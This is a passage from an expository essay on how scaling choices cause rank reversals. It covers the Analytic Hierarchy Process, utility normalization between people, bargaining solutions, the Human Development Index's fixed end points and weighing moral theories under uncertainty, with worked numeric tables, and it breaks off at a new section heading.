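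In *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, Kazibudzki (2022) rejects the example as evidence because scores derived from human comparisons are only estimates. Estimation error could explain a small change in B's lead of 0.02, but it can't explain why A gains a lead of 0.08 when nobody has changed any comparisons.

### Dividing by the best option

As a remedy, Belton and Gear proposed dividing the scores on each criterion by the largest one, so that the best option gets 1. Saaty and his colleagues later adopted this scale as the "ideal mode". Mazurek and Calvo credit it to Saaty and Luis Vargas, but *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (de Farias Aires and Ferreira, 2018) traces it to Belton and Gear's article, as do most accounts. A copy can't raise the largest score, so adding D has no effect, and B stays ahead of A by 0.70 to 0.67.

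Suppose the new option is E instead, which scores 18 on the first criterion and 1 on the others. E scores twice as high as B on the first criterion, so B's normalized score there falls from 1 to 0.5. A's also halves, but only from 0.11 to 0.06. A now ranks first with 0.65, followed by B with 0.54 and E with 0.41.

| Scale and menu | A | B | New option | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum: A, B, C | 0.45 | 0.47 | – | B |
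| Divide by the sum: A, B, C, D | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 | A |
| Divide by the best: A, B, C | 0.67 | 0.70 | – | B |
| Divide by the best: A, B, C, D | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 | B and D tie |
| Divide by the best: A, B, C, E | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.41 | A |
| Divide by the best of A, B and C, then add E | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | E |

A less extreme E would also put A ahead of B. Any score above 72/7, or about 10.3, on the first criterion is enough, so an option 15 per cent better than B on that criterion would do it. Barzilai and Golany (1991), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*, describe the same pattern, in which the scores don't change until a new option passes a threshold. Barzilai and Golany credit the observation to Saaty and Vargas (1984), in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*. Mazurek and Calvo nevertheless recommend the ideal mode as a scale that doesn't depend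 on the set of options. That is true only if any option added is not the best on any criterion.

The fault has occurred in a real decision. Two analysts, Roper-Lowe and Sharp, used the ideal mode to help British Airways choose a computer operating system from three candidates, and DB2 scored slightly higher than TPF. Holder (1990), in *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, removed the third candidate, which had finished last. That candidate had been the best on some of the 15 criteria, so removing it raised the other two's scores on those criteria, and TPF beat DB2 by 0.68 to 0.62. Holder didn't have the original comparisons and assumed they were consistent.

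Saaty proposed keeping the original options as the standard. In *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, he compares each option added later only with the best of the original ones, and lets its score exceed 1 if it is better. In the last row of the table, E therefore gets 2 on the first criterion, B stays ahead of A, and E wins.

This stops later additions from reordering the earlier options, but the result now depends on when options arrive. With the same comparisons, A wins if E is on the first list and E wins if it arrives a day later, so whoever decides when the first list closes can choose between the two results.

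### Whether a reversal can be right

Saaty held that some reversals are legitimate. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describe a woman who finds two hats in a shop and slightly prefers the first. When the clerk brings out another copy of that hat, she may buy the less preferred one instead, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. They conclude that dividing by the sum is right when uniqueness matters and the ideal mode is right when it doesn't.

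Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, answers that if scarcity matters, it should be a separate criterion. Saaty and colleagues reject this because a criterion that counts options would make each option's score depend on the others. But dividing by the sum already does that, and it doesn't let the user choose how much weight scarcity gets. Schoner also questions what makes an option a copy. Suppose someone choosing a summer sport rates tennis above golf, then discovers hiking, which happens to get the same scores as tennis on enjoyment and exercise. The AHP may now recommend golf, although this person prefers both tennis and hiking to golf and nothing has become less scarce.

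Holder's result is even harder to explain by scarcity. An earlier study had used the AHP to rank 16 Israeli football teams on six criteria. Holder added three identical imaginary teams that tied for best on player quality and for worst on the other five criteria. The teams in third and fourth place swapped positions, even though Holder had copied neither of them.

Schoner accepts some reversals. He uses an old example in which a diner orders steak because he doubts that the cook can manage salmon. When the diner hears that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, he decides that the cook must be good and switches to salmon. He has learned something about the cook, so he would still order salmon if the frogs' legs ran out. Schoner's test is whether the old ranking comes back when the new option is withdrawn. In Belton and Gear's example it does, so the reversal can't come from anything the user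 learned from D.

Saaty also offers a rule for when to preserve rankings. He would preserve them for students applying to a university or patients to a hospital, since the evaluators don't control who applies and fairness requires a stable order. Where people control which options to consider, he thinks the ranking may reasonably change. That may be harmless when one person decides alone. For a group, the rule is backwards, because a ranking that depends on the list of options is most open to abuse when someone controls the list.

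### What a criterion's weight means

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, went further than Belton and Gear and called the method's rankings arbitrary. He objected to the assumption that users can set the weights of the criteria without considering the options. Pérez (1995), in *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP*, took the milder view that reversals do not invalidate the method but do require its users to identify the situations it suits.

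Schoner shows what is wrong with the assumption by giving houses a value for location, size and condition in a common unit.

| House | Location | Size | Condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Second | 4 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| Third | 20 | 2 | 8 | 30 |

Location is worth four times as much as size in the first house, but size is worth two and a half times as much as location in the second, so there is no general answer to which matters more. If a user divides by the sum, the right weight for each criterion is its share of the value of all the houses on the list. For location, that is 24/45 (53 per cent) with two houses and 44/75 (59 per cent) with three. A user who keeps the first set of weights after adding the third house gets totals of 0.39, 0.25 and 0.36. These are wrong, because the first house should be worth twice as much as the second and the same as the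 third.

So the criterion weights have to change when the list of options changes. Schoner's simplest method is to choose one option as a link, give it 1 on every criterion, and ask how much its location is worth compared with its size. Any option on the list can be the link, as long as the answers are consistent. Dyer proposed combining the AHP with multiattribute utility theory, in which users set each criterion's weight together with the scale on which they score it.

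Barzilai and Golany avoid normalization by multiplying ratios. In Belton and Gear's example, A's score divided by B's is 1/9 on the first criterion, 9 on the second and 8/9 on the third. The product is 8/9, so B ranks ahead of A, and neither D nor E can change that. They also claim that no normalization can prevent reversals, but their argument covers only scales computed from the options on the list.

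Saaty and colleagues object that multiplication fails when criteria share a unit. If a machine's price and running costs are both in dollars, the right total is their sum, and multiplying them can rank two machines differently. This objection is sound. Multiplication also requires a meaningful zero, as noted for products of utilities.

Schoner's and Dyer's remedies work because one decision-maker can say how much location is worth in terms of size. When the scores belong to different people, nobody can say how much Alice's score is worth in terms of Bob's without already having a way to compare the two people, so the comparison depends on the anchors.

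### From criteria to people

AHP scores are ratios with a meaningful zero, so one anchor, the best option, is enough to fix the scale. A person's utility function has no natural zero, so scoring utilities against that person's ideal option requires a second reference point. The main proposals differ in which point they choose.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, writing about how to weigh moral theories against one another, has suggested equalizing the distance from each theory's mean to its maximum. Applied to people, this makes a person's effective weight 1 divided by the distance from their mean rating to their maximum. In Ann and Bob's vote, where Ann rates X, Y and Z at 1, 0 and 0.1 and Bob rates them at 0.05, 1 and 0, X wins by 1.66 to 1.54. If the menu setter lists Y twice, Bob's mean moves closer to his maximum and his weight rises, while Ann's mean falls and her weight drops. Y then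 wins by 2.05 to 1.48. A menu setter who wants Y can therefore copy Y itself, whereas under variance normalization they would have to copy X.

In 2000 the economist Uzi Segal proposed that all dictatorships are equally bad. As Karni and Weymark describe it, his setting is the division of a bundle of resources among several people, and a dictatorship gives one person the whole bundle and everyone else nothing. Suppose society adds up weighted utilities and is indifferent about who the dictator is. If Bob replaces Alice as dictator, Alice loses the difference between her utility from everything and her utility from nothing, and Bob gains the same difference on his scale. The weighted loss and gain must cancel, so each person's weight has to be 1 divided by the gap between their utility from everything and from nothing. This is relative utilitarianism with both anchors fixed by the bundle.

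Nobody can move these anchors by proposing or withdrawing a particular division, but whoever decides what is in the bundle can. Suppose two heirs each value a field at 10 and getting nothing at 0, so their claims to the field count equally. If the executor adds a piano to the bundle, and only the second heir wants it and values it at 10, her range grows to 20. Her claim to the field then counts half as much as the first heir's.

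### Measuring from a disagreement point

Bargaining theory, the study of how parties divide the gains from an agreement, measures utility from a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 solution scores each person from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at their ideal, the best outcome they could get without leaving anyone else worse off than under disagreement. It picks the best outcome, possibly a lottery, that gives everyone the same score. The relative utilitarian bargaining solution uses the same scale but picks the outcome with the largest sum of scores. John Nash's older solution does not use the ideal and maximizes the product of everyone's gains over disagreement.

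In the town's choice between a park, a library and a car park, Alice rates the options 10, 8 and 0, and Bob rates them 0, 1 and 4. Suppose the plot stays derelict if they can't agree, and Bob rates that outcome 0.

| Alice's rating of the derelict plot | Relative utilitarian solution | Kalai and Smorodinsky | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Library | 35% chance of the car park, otherwise the library | 33% chance of the car park, otherwise the library |
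| −10 | Car park | 57% chance of the car park, otherwise the library | 96% chance of the car park, otherwise the library |

All three solutions shift in Bob's favour when the derelict plot becomes worse for Alice. Whoever decides what happens without an agreement has the same power over Alice's weight as someone who can add an option she dreads to the menu. But a fallback is harder to invent, because it has to be something that would really happen.

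Many decisions have no obvious fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, face this problem when they treat moral theories as bargaining parties inside one undecided person. The theories can't leave the negotiation, so the disagreement point has to be set some other way. One candidate combines each theory's worst available result, which is also the lower anchor in range normalization. Another is a lottery over the theories' favourite options, which doesn't change when a very bad option is added. A third is something outside the set of options, such as doing nothing.

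Their example of a bad option is a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter morally.

| Proposal | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that harms many rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the grant-maker finds the two theories equally likely and uses range normalization. Without the migraine proposal, eradication wins with a score of 1.4, and the other options score 1.0 each. Adding the proposal increases the first theory's range from 10 to 70, and cash transfers then beat eradication by 1.86 to 1.83. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the migraine proposal clearly shouldn't matter, since neither theory ranks it above any other option.

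They propose computing the anchors only from undominated options. (An option is dominated if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.) This excludes the migraine proposal, and eradication wins again. But if the researchers promise slightly more for humans than cash transfers provide, say 10.1, no other proposal dominates theirs. Their proposal then sets the lower anchor again, and cash transfers win by 1.85 to 1.82.

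The rule also excludes options that were useful in the calculation. In the vote on P, Q and R, both voters rate R below P, so the rule excludes R, and P and Q tie just as they did when the menu setter removed R.

Nash's solution is less affected by changes to the menu if the disagreement point is fixed independently of it. Removing options to which the solution gives no probability then leaves its choice unchanged. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note the usual objection that a party might reasonably aspire to more when its best possible result improves. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's property with a requirement that takes such aspirations into account, so adding an option that becomes one party's favourite can change their solution even if that option isn't chosen.

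### The best conceivable outcome

A more drastic way to stop E from changing the scale is to define the ideal independently of the menu. Saaty describes the ideal on an intangible criterion as "the best conceivable alternative". If Belton and Gear's assessors had always regarded 18 as the best conceivable score on the first criterion, A would beat B by 0.65 to 0.54, with or without E. If they had regarded 9 as the best, B would win. Fixing the ideal this way prevents whoever sets the menu from changing the result, but it lets whoever states the ideal decide whether A or B wins.

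Saaty doubts that any ideal can be permanent, because options that nobody had imagined keep turning up. Assessors who thought 9 was the limit may revise it after seeing E. If they then rescore the old options, adding E has changed the scale, and a menu setter could add it for that purpose. Writing down the ideal before anyone sees the options prevents this, but it sometimes means keeping a standard that everyone now knows is too low.

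With people, a vivid imagination becomes a handicap, as on Hausman's scale, because a longer scale means a smaller effective weight.

If only the upper anchor is moved off the menu, a menu setter can still change the outcome by adding a bad option. Suppose Alice can imagine nothing better than P, and Bob nothing better than Q. If the lower anchor is still the worst option on the menu, adding option D, which Alice dreads, elects Q just as before.

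Taking the worst conceivable outcome as the lower anchor removes that power, but then each person's scale depends on how bad they consider that outcome. If Alice regards some remote catastrophe as far worse than anything Bob can imagine, her preference for a park over a library counts for almost nothing in the total, even though nobody has proposed the catastrophe.

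## The Human Development Index and its move to fixed end points

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has used both kinds of anchor in its Human Development Index (HDI), which was first published in 1990 and ranks countries by health, education and income combined. The countries are the options, and the three dimensions are the criteria. In the first reports, UNDP scored each country between the worst and best values in that year's data, so a change in one country could move the scores of all the others. It fixed the end points in 1994, went back to observed maxima in 2010, and has used fixed values again since 2014.

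### The formula

UNDP scores each indicator by range normalization, as (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum). Over the years, it has changed where it gets the minimum and maximum. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) list the current minimums and maximums and use Benin as a worked example. The table adds Malawi, with 2023 figures from UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025).

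| | Minimum | Maximum | Benin | Score | Malawi | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 20 | 85 | 60.8 | 0.628 | 67.4 | 0.729 |
| Expected schooling for children (years) | 0 | 18 | 10.4 | 0.578 | 9.9 | 0.550 |
| Average schooling of adults (years) | 0 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.213 | 5.2 | 0.347 |
| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 | $3,806 | 0.550 | $1,634 | 0.422 |

The formula uses the logarithm of income because UNDP assumes that each extra dollar adds less to what people can do than the last. The education score is the average of the two schooling scores, which is 0.396 for Benin and 0.448 for Malawi. The HDI is the cube root of the product of the health, education and income scores. Malawi gets 0.517 and ranks 172nd of 193 countries. Benin gets 0.515 and ranks 173rd, although its income is more than twice as high.

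### How a new lowest value reorders two other countries

Until 2010 UNDP averaged the three dimension scores instead of multiplying them. Suppose it still averaged them, and also took the end points from the countries in its ranking, as the first reports did. In the 2023 figures, life expectancy ranges from 54.5 years in Nigeria to 85.7 in San Marino. Morocco has a longer life expectancy than South Africa, but its adults are less educated and its income is lower.

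| | Morocco | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 75.3 | 66.1 |
| Health score | 0.667 | 0.372 |
| Education score | 0.499 | 0.665 |
| Income score | 0.461 | 0.545 |
| Average | **0.542** | 0.527 |
| Health score after a country with a life expectancy of 45 joins | 0.744 | 0.518 |
| New average | 0.568 | **0.576** |

The newcomer's schooling and income fall within the existing ranges, so only the health scale changes. It grows from 31.2 to 40.7 years, which reduces the effective weight of a year of life by 23 per cent. Morocco's lead on health shrinks from 0.295 to 0.226. This is less than South Africa's combined lead of 0.250 on education and income, so South Africa overtakes Morocco. Any newcomer with a life expectancy below about 48.9 years would have the same effect. On the present fixed scale, South Africa leads Morocco by 0.741 to 0.710, whichever countries join.

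Observed end points could also make a country's score fall while its own figures improved. If the highest life expectancy rose from 85.7 to 88 years, Morocco could gain a year of life expectancy and its health score would still drop from 0.667 to 0.651.

This can happen without anyone manipulating the list, because the list depends largely on which countries have usable data. The Central African Republic had no rank for 2022 and entered the 2023 ranking at 191st. UNDP gives no HDI for Monaco, which lacks figures for income and adult schooling. Monaco's life expectancy of 86.4 years is higher than any ranked country's, so under the old method its entry would have lowered every other country's health score.

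### The end points of 1994, 2010 and 2014

The first fixed values appeared in UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* (1994). The economists Sudhir Anand and Amartya Sen wrote a methodological paper, *Human Development Index* (1994), in preparation for the report. In 1970, Sen had already doubted the zero-to-one scale for people's utilities.

| | 1994 | 2010 | Since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 25 to 85 | 20 to about 83.2 | 20 to 85 |
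| Adult literacy | 0 to 100% | Not used | Not used |
| Average schooling of adults (years) | 0 to 15 | 0 to highest observed | 0 to 15 |
| Expected schooling for children (years) | Not used | 0 to highest observed | 0 to 18 |
| Income per person | $200 to $40,000 | $163 to $108,211 | $100 to $75,000 |

Fixed end points make each country's score depend only on its own figures, so scores from different years can be compared. The change may have looked like a technicality at the time, since Sagar and Najam (1998) counted 1991 as the only year in which UNDP had significantly changed the method in *Human development index*, their review of the index's first years.

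Comparisons over time are now among the main uses of the index. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) states that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020, and that at the current pace the world would reach very high human development around 2060 instead of around 2030. "Very high" means an HDI of at least 0.800, a threshold that UNDP calculated from the spread of countries' figures over 2004–2013 and has kept since 2014. If the category were instead the top quarter of countries each year, it would contain a quarter of them however much they all improved.

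The 2010 maxima were the highest values any country had recorded between 1980 and 2010, according to The English School's *New HDI 2010*, a summary of that year's method. Going back to observed values did less harm than it would have earlier, because UNDP began multiplying the dimension scores in the same year. If the highest life expectancy rises, every country's health score and product shrink by the same percentage, so the order of the countries stays the same.

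A minimum doesn't cancel in this way, because the formula subtracts it from each country's value. In 2010 the income minimum of $163 was also an observed value, so one country's very bad year could still affect how others ranked. If the 2025 method used a minimum of $163 instead of $100, with everything else unchanged, Benin would overtake Malawi, scoring 0.503 to Malawi's 0.497.

UNDP's reasons for its current minima vary in strength. It chose 20 years for life expectancy because no country in the 20th century had a lower figure, and zero for schooling because societies can subsist without formal education. It chose $100 for income, arguing that official statistics miss much of the subsistence and non-market production in the poorest economies. That supports a low minimum but doesn't explain why it should be $100 rather than $163.

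### What a year of life is worth

Fixing the end points also fixes how much gain in one dimension makes up for a loss in another. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, argues that people need to know these trade-offs to properly assess or use a composite index.

The trade-off between life expectancy and income follows from the formula. For a country with life expectancy L and income y, one more year of life raises the logarithm of the HDI by about 1/(3(L − 20)). One more dollar raises it by about 1/(3y × ln(y/100)). Dividing the first by the second gives the value of a year of life in dollars of annual income per person:

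y × ln(y/100) ÷ (L − 20)

On the 2023 figures, a year of life expectancy is worth about $96 of income per person in Malawi and about $6,700 in Germany. The gap is partly due to Germany's higher income, but a year is also worth a smaller share of income in Malawi (6 per cent) than in Germany (11 per cent). If UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the scores, with the same end points, a year would be worth 10 per cent of income everywhere, or about $166 in Malawi.

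These figures illustrate the main complaint in Ravallion's *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). He finds that the 2010 version greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that it values extra schooling at many times its economic return. In Malawi, under the current formula, an additional year of schooling for both adults and children raises the index as much as a 46 per cent rise in income.

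The dollar value of a year of life in the index depends on the minima but not on the maxima of 85 years and $75,000. Raising the income minimum to $163 would cut that value in Malawi from $96 to about $80. If the index averaged its components instead of multiplying them, the maxima would matter too, because a wider scale for life expectancy makes each year count for less. Among countries below the ceilings, the only maxima that affect the ranking are the two for schooling. UNDP averages the two schooling scores before multiplying, so the ratio of their maxima, 18 to 15, determines how much a year of children's expected schooling counts relative to a year of adults' schooling.

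Francisco Rodriguez, who had worked on the 2010 report, defended the new index. According to Ravallion's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Rodriguez claimed that the trade-offs were not relevant to the HDI and that it was even "incorrect" to calculate them. Ravallion replied that Rodriguez also criticized the old index for assuming constant trade-offs, a criticism that makes sense only if trade-offs matter. Ravallion's argument is stronger, because any ranking has to weigh one dimension against another, even if, as UNDP might say, the index describes countries and doesn't advise them on what to give up. Malawi ranks above Benin only because the formula counts its longer lives and better-educated adults for more than Benin's higher income.

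NYU DRI's post *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* answers the charge that the new index is biased against Africa by arguing that its results would be odd for an index with that bias. This is a reasonable test of the ranking, but it doesn't show that the index's trade-offs are right.

The two tests can disagree. Ravallion proposed replacing the HDI with one of the economist Satya Chakravarty's family of indices. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that those indices have clearly more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. The article traces each problem to particular axioms and shows how to build an index without them. But if people's judgements about trade-offs conflict with their judgements about rankings, changing the end points alone is unlikely to satisfy both.

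### Countries above the maximum

Countries can exceed a fixed maximum, and UNDP gives those that do a score of 1 on that indicator, however far above it they are. In 2023, nine countries had incomes above the $75,000 maximum, and 15 of the 193 ranked countries were above the 18-year maximum for expected schooling.

UNDP deliberately capped income at $75,000 so that income above that level would not directly raise a country's HDI or improve its rank. The cap has a large effect at the top of the table, where Iceland ranks first with 0.972 and Norway and Switzerland share second place with 0.970. If UNDP removed only the income cap, Norway would lead with 0.989, Liechtenstein would rise from 17th to third, and Iceland would fall to fourth.

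UNDP calls its maxima aspirational targets. The maximum of 18 years for expected schooling corresponds to a master's degree in most countries. The maximum of 15 years for average adult schooling was the highest figure that UNDP projected for 2025, and Germany had the highest actual figure in 2023, at 14.3. Life expectancy in Hong Kong and San Marino was above the 85-year maximum in 2023, and UNDP's current figures put Monaco above it in every year since 2011, three years before UNDP set the present scale.

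### Who revises the numbers

The income end points have stayed at $100 and $75,000 but have fallen in real terms. UNDP stated them in 2011 dollars in notes based on 2018 data, in 2017 dollars in the *Technical notes* to its 2023/24 report, and in 2021 dollars in the 2025 notes. Both limits fell because a dollar bought less in 2021 than in 2011. A lower minimum favours poorer countries, as with Malawi and Benin, and a lower maximum puts more countries above the cap.

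UNDP also uses end points to make an explicit judgement in its Gender Development Index, which compares the HDI of women with that of men. It scores women's life expectancy between 22.5 and 87.5 years and men's between 17.5 and 82.5, to allow for an average biological advantage of five years for women. In Ecuador, women live 5.4 years longer than men, but their health scores are almost equal, at 0.887 and 0.879. On the HDI's ordinary scale, they would be 0.925 and 0.842. Someone who attributes part of the five-year gap to men's working conditions or smoking would choose different end points and find that men in Ecuador are worse off.

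UNDP's Human Development Report Office makes these choices, much as a public buyer chooses a published reference price. In *Human Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Hsu, Tapia and colleagues, 2026), a presentation at an event alongside the UN Statistical Commission, the office's staff said they consult a Statistical Advisory Panel, report regularly to the commission, and give national statistical offices advance notice of the calendar and data sources. This notice lets a government question its own country's data but gives it no say over the end points.

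Raising the life expectancy maximum from 85 to 90 would change few countries' ranks at first. It would lower the health score of every country below 85 by the same percentage, so their order relative to one another would not change. Hong Kong, which is above 85 and now shares eighth place with the Netherlands, would move ahead.

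## Scaling over a fixed universal set of options

The UNDP could fix its end points because a year of life expectancy is the same unit in every country. People's utilities have no common unit, so nobody can publish a minimum and a maximum that apply to both Alice and Bob. A scale that no menu setter can change must instead come from a fixed set of options. This method computes each person's range or variance once, over a universal set much larger than any single menu, and uses the resulting weights in every decision. The difficulty is choosing the universal set.

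### All possible alternatives

According to Peitler and Schlag, Dhillon and Mertens implicitly assume that society has a single ranking of all alternatives, regardless of which are available. In their theorem, each person's utility is therefore 0 at the worst and 1 at the best of all possible alternatives, including unavailable ones.

Peitler and Schlag also derive this rule, in a companion to their theorem on scaling over the menu. They keep Arrow's assumption that the menu doesn't affect the ranking and weaken IIA instead. Under their weaker condition, people's opinions about an unavailable alternative cannot affect the ranking if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the other alternatives. An unavailable alternative can still affect the ranking if somebody likes or dislikes it more than all the others.

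They defend this with an example from the economist Pearce. A planner chooses between x and y for five children. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, those four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only x and y, x wins by 4 to 1, because four of the five children prefer it. Now suppose the scale also covers four other possible alternatives, in each of which a different one of the first four children dies and the others get 1,001 toys. If every child puts 1,000 toys at 0.999 on the scale from death to 1,001 toys, y wins by 4.995 to 4.

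The result in this example also depends heavily on the list of possible alternatives. If the planner leaves out one of the four extra deaths, y becomes the worst option for the child concerned. That child then gives y 0 and x 1, and x wins by 4 to 3.996. This happens however little the children care about the extra toy, as long as they care at all.

Peitler and Schlag similarly criticize a related theory by Sprumont, which scales utilities over a set that the planner considers relevant. They object that a planner could justify nearly any decision by picking the set to suit it. They say their own axioms determine the relevant set, but the axioms only determine whether the scale covers the menu or all possible alternatives. The modeller still has to specify which alternatives are possible.

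Peitler and Schlag illustrate the effect with a policy question about a monopolist that sells to two groups of customers. It would charge $30 if it had to set a single price. If it could charge the groups separately, it would charge $20 to the price-sensitive group and $35 to the other. Peitler and Schlag measure each group's benefit by its consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. They take the possible alternatives to be all pairs of prices at or above the cost of production, which is zero here. The best case for buyers is then a price of zero, and the worst is a price at which they buy nothing.

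| | Surplus at one price | Score | Surplus at separate prices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-sensitive group | $2,500 | 0.06 | $10,000 | 0.25 |
| Other group | $80,000 | 0.33 | $61,250 | 0.25 |

If 40 per cent of customers are price-sensitive, scaling over the universal set makes separate prices win with an average score of 0.25, against 0.22 for one price. If the scale covered only the two policies under discussion, range normalization would amount to majority rule, and one price would win by 60 per cent to 40. A planner who can choose between these two sets can therefore determine which policy wins.

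### Lockhart's rule and the cycle

The most detailed work on universal sets comes from moral philosophy. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of someone with £20 who could eat out or buy bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know all the facts and still not know what she ought to do, because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. Philosophers describe her as having credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1, in several moral theories. One proposal is to choose the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for it, and its expected choice-worthiness is the average across theories, weighted by her credence in each.

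This raises the same problem as adding up the utilities of different people, because nothing in two moral theories determines how a unit of one compares with a unit of the other. Credences play the part that numbers of voters play in an election. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concentrate on moral theories, but they believe their arguments are also relevant to comparisons between people.

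In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In each situation, it treats the best available option as equally right on every theory, and the worst available option likewise. This is range normalization over the menu, and so a narrow method, whereas a broad method sets one scale for all the decisions that might arise. (The two terms come from Sen.)

Andrew Sepielli objected in 2013 that Lockhart's rule is arbitrary, since one could equally well equalize the mean and the maximum, and that it leads to inconsistent choices from one decision to the next. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord extend the inconsistency objection to every narrow statistical method, including those based on variance. They consider someone with credence 0.4 in one theory and 0.3 in each of two others.

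| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second theory | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third theory | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With only two options, every narrow method amounts to majority rule, so the option with more credence behind it wins. The person would therefore choose B over A (0.7 to 0.3, because the first and third theories favour B), C over B (0.7 to 0.3) and A over C (0.6 to 0.4).

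The same happens with ten voters in groups of four, three and three. If the menu setter holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, they can make any of the three options win by leaving it out of the first vote.

A fixed scale removes the cycle. Suppose each theory's scale always runs from its worst to its best of the three options, even when only two are on offer. C then scores 0.55, B 0.50 and A 0.45 on every menu, so C beats both A and B. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord see the cycle as a reason to reject narrow methods, though not necessarily a decisive one.

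### Putting two questions together

Under narrow methods, a menu setter can also change the outcome without adding or removing options, by deciding whether people answer two questions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found this problem in Nash's bargaining solution. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in two moral theories.

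| | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund work on extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund work on extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the two questions separately, Nash's solution is to flip a fair coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one decision with four options, the solution is the second row, which is worth 9 on both.

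Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that maximizing expected choice-worthiness has no direct equivalent of this problem if the theories treat the two questions as separable. That is true if the scale stays the same, but Lockhart's rule changes the scale when the set of options changes. Suppose Jenny has 51 per cent credence in the utilitarian theory. If she takes the questions separately, she follows the utilitarian theory on both, so she kills one person and funds the work on extinction. If she takes them together, that combination scores only 0.51, while letting two die and funding the work on extinction scores 0.95.

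On a fixed scale, Jenny reaches the same answers whether she considers the questions together or separately. If the two theories share a unit, the common-sense theory has 19 units at stake in the killing and the utilitarian theory only 1, and the stakes are reversed in the donation. She therefore lets two die and funds the work on extinction.

### A sequence that is worse on every theory

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that narrow variance normalization can recommend a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative according to every theory under consideration. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and expects to read a new paper that will raise their credence in one of them to 0.6, but doesn't know which. Their choice after reading the paper depends on which theory it supports.

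| News favours | Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

Each menu has only two options, so variance normalization follows the theory with more credence and recommends going up in both cases. If theory 1 is true, the chance that the news favours it is 0.6, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on theory 1. By symmetry, its expected value is also 3.4 on theory 2. Always going down is better on both theories, with a value of 4. Lockhart's rule fails in the same way, as does a version of the Borda count for moral theories.

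To answer the objection that the stakes here depend strangely on the news, Gustafsson gives a longer example in which a separate random event determines the stakes. The recommended plan is still worse on both theories, at 5.3 compared with 6.

Committees can have the same problem. Suppose one group holds six of ten seats this year and another group holds six next year. Each year the committee chooses between an option worth 5 to the majority group and 1 to the other, and a compromise worth 4 to each. Under narrow normalization the majority's option wins both years, so each group gets a total of 6 instead of the 8 it would get from compromising.

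Gustafsson's argument doesn't apply to the broad version. In his first example, going up when the news favours theory 1 gains one unit on that theory and loses three on the other. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, this is worthwhile only if a unit of theory 1 counts more than twice as much as a unit of theory 2. Going up when the news favours theory 2 is worthwhile only if a unit of theory 2 counts more than twice as much as a unit of theory 1. No fixed scale satisfies both conditions, so someone who keeps the same scale will never follow the bad plan. Gustafsson notes that maximizing expected value avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate between theories stays the same, even if that rate is arbitrary.

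He has other objections to the broad version. Sepielli had suggested scaling over all possible options, but Gustafsson and Sepielli both point out that some theories have no best possible option. For example, total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their total happiness, which could always be greater. The range is then infinite, and the variance may be undefined.

### Averaging over the decisions that might arise

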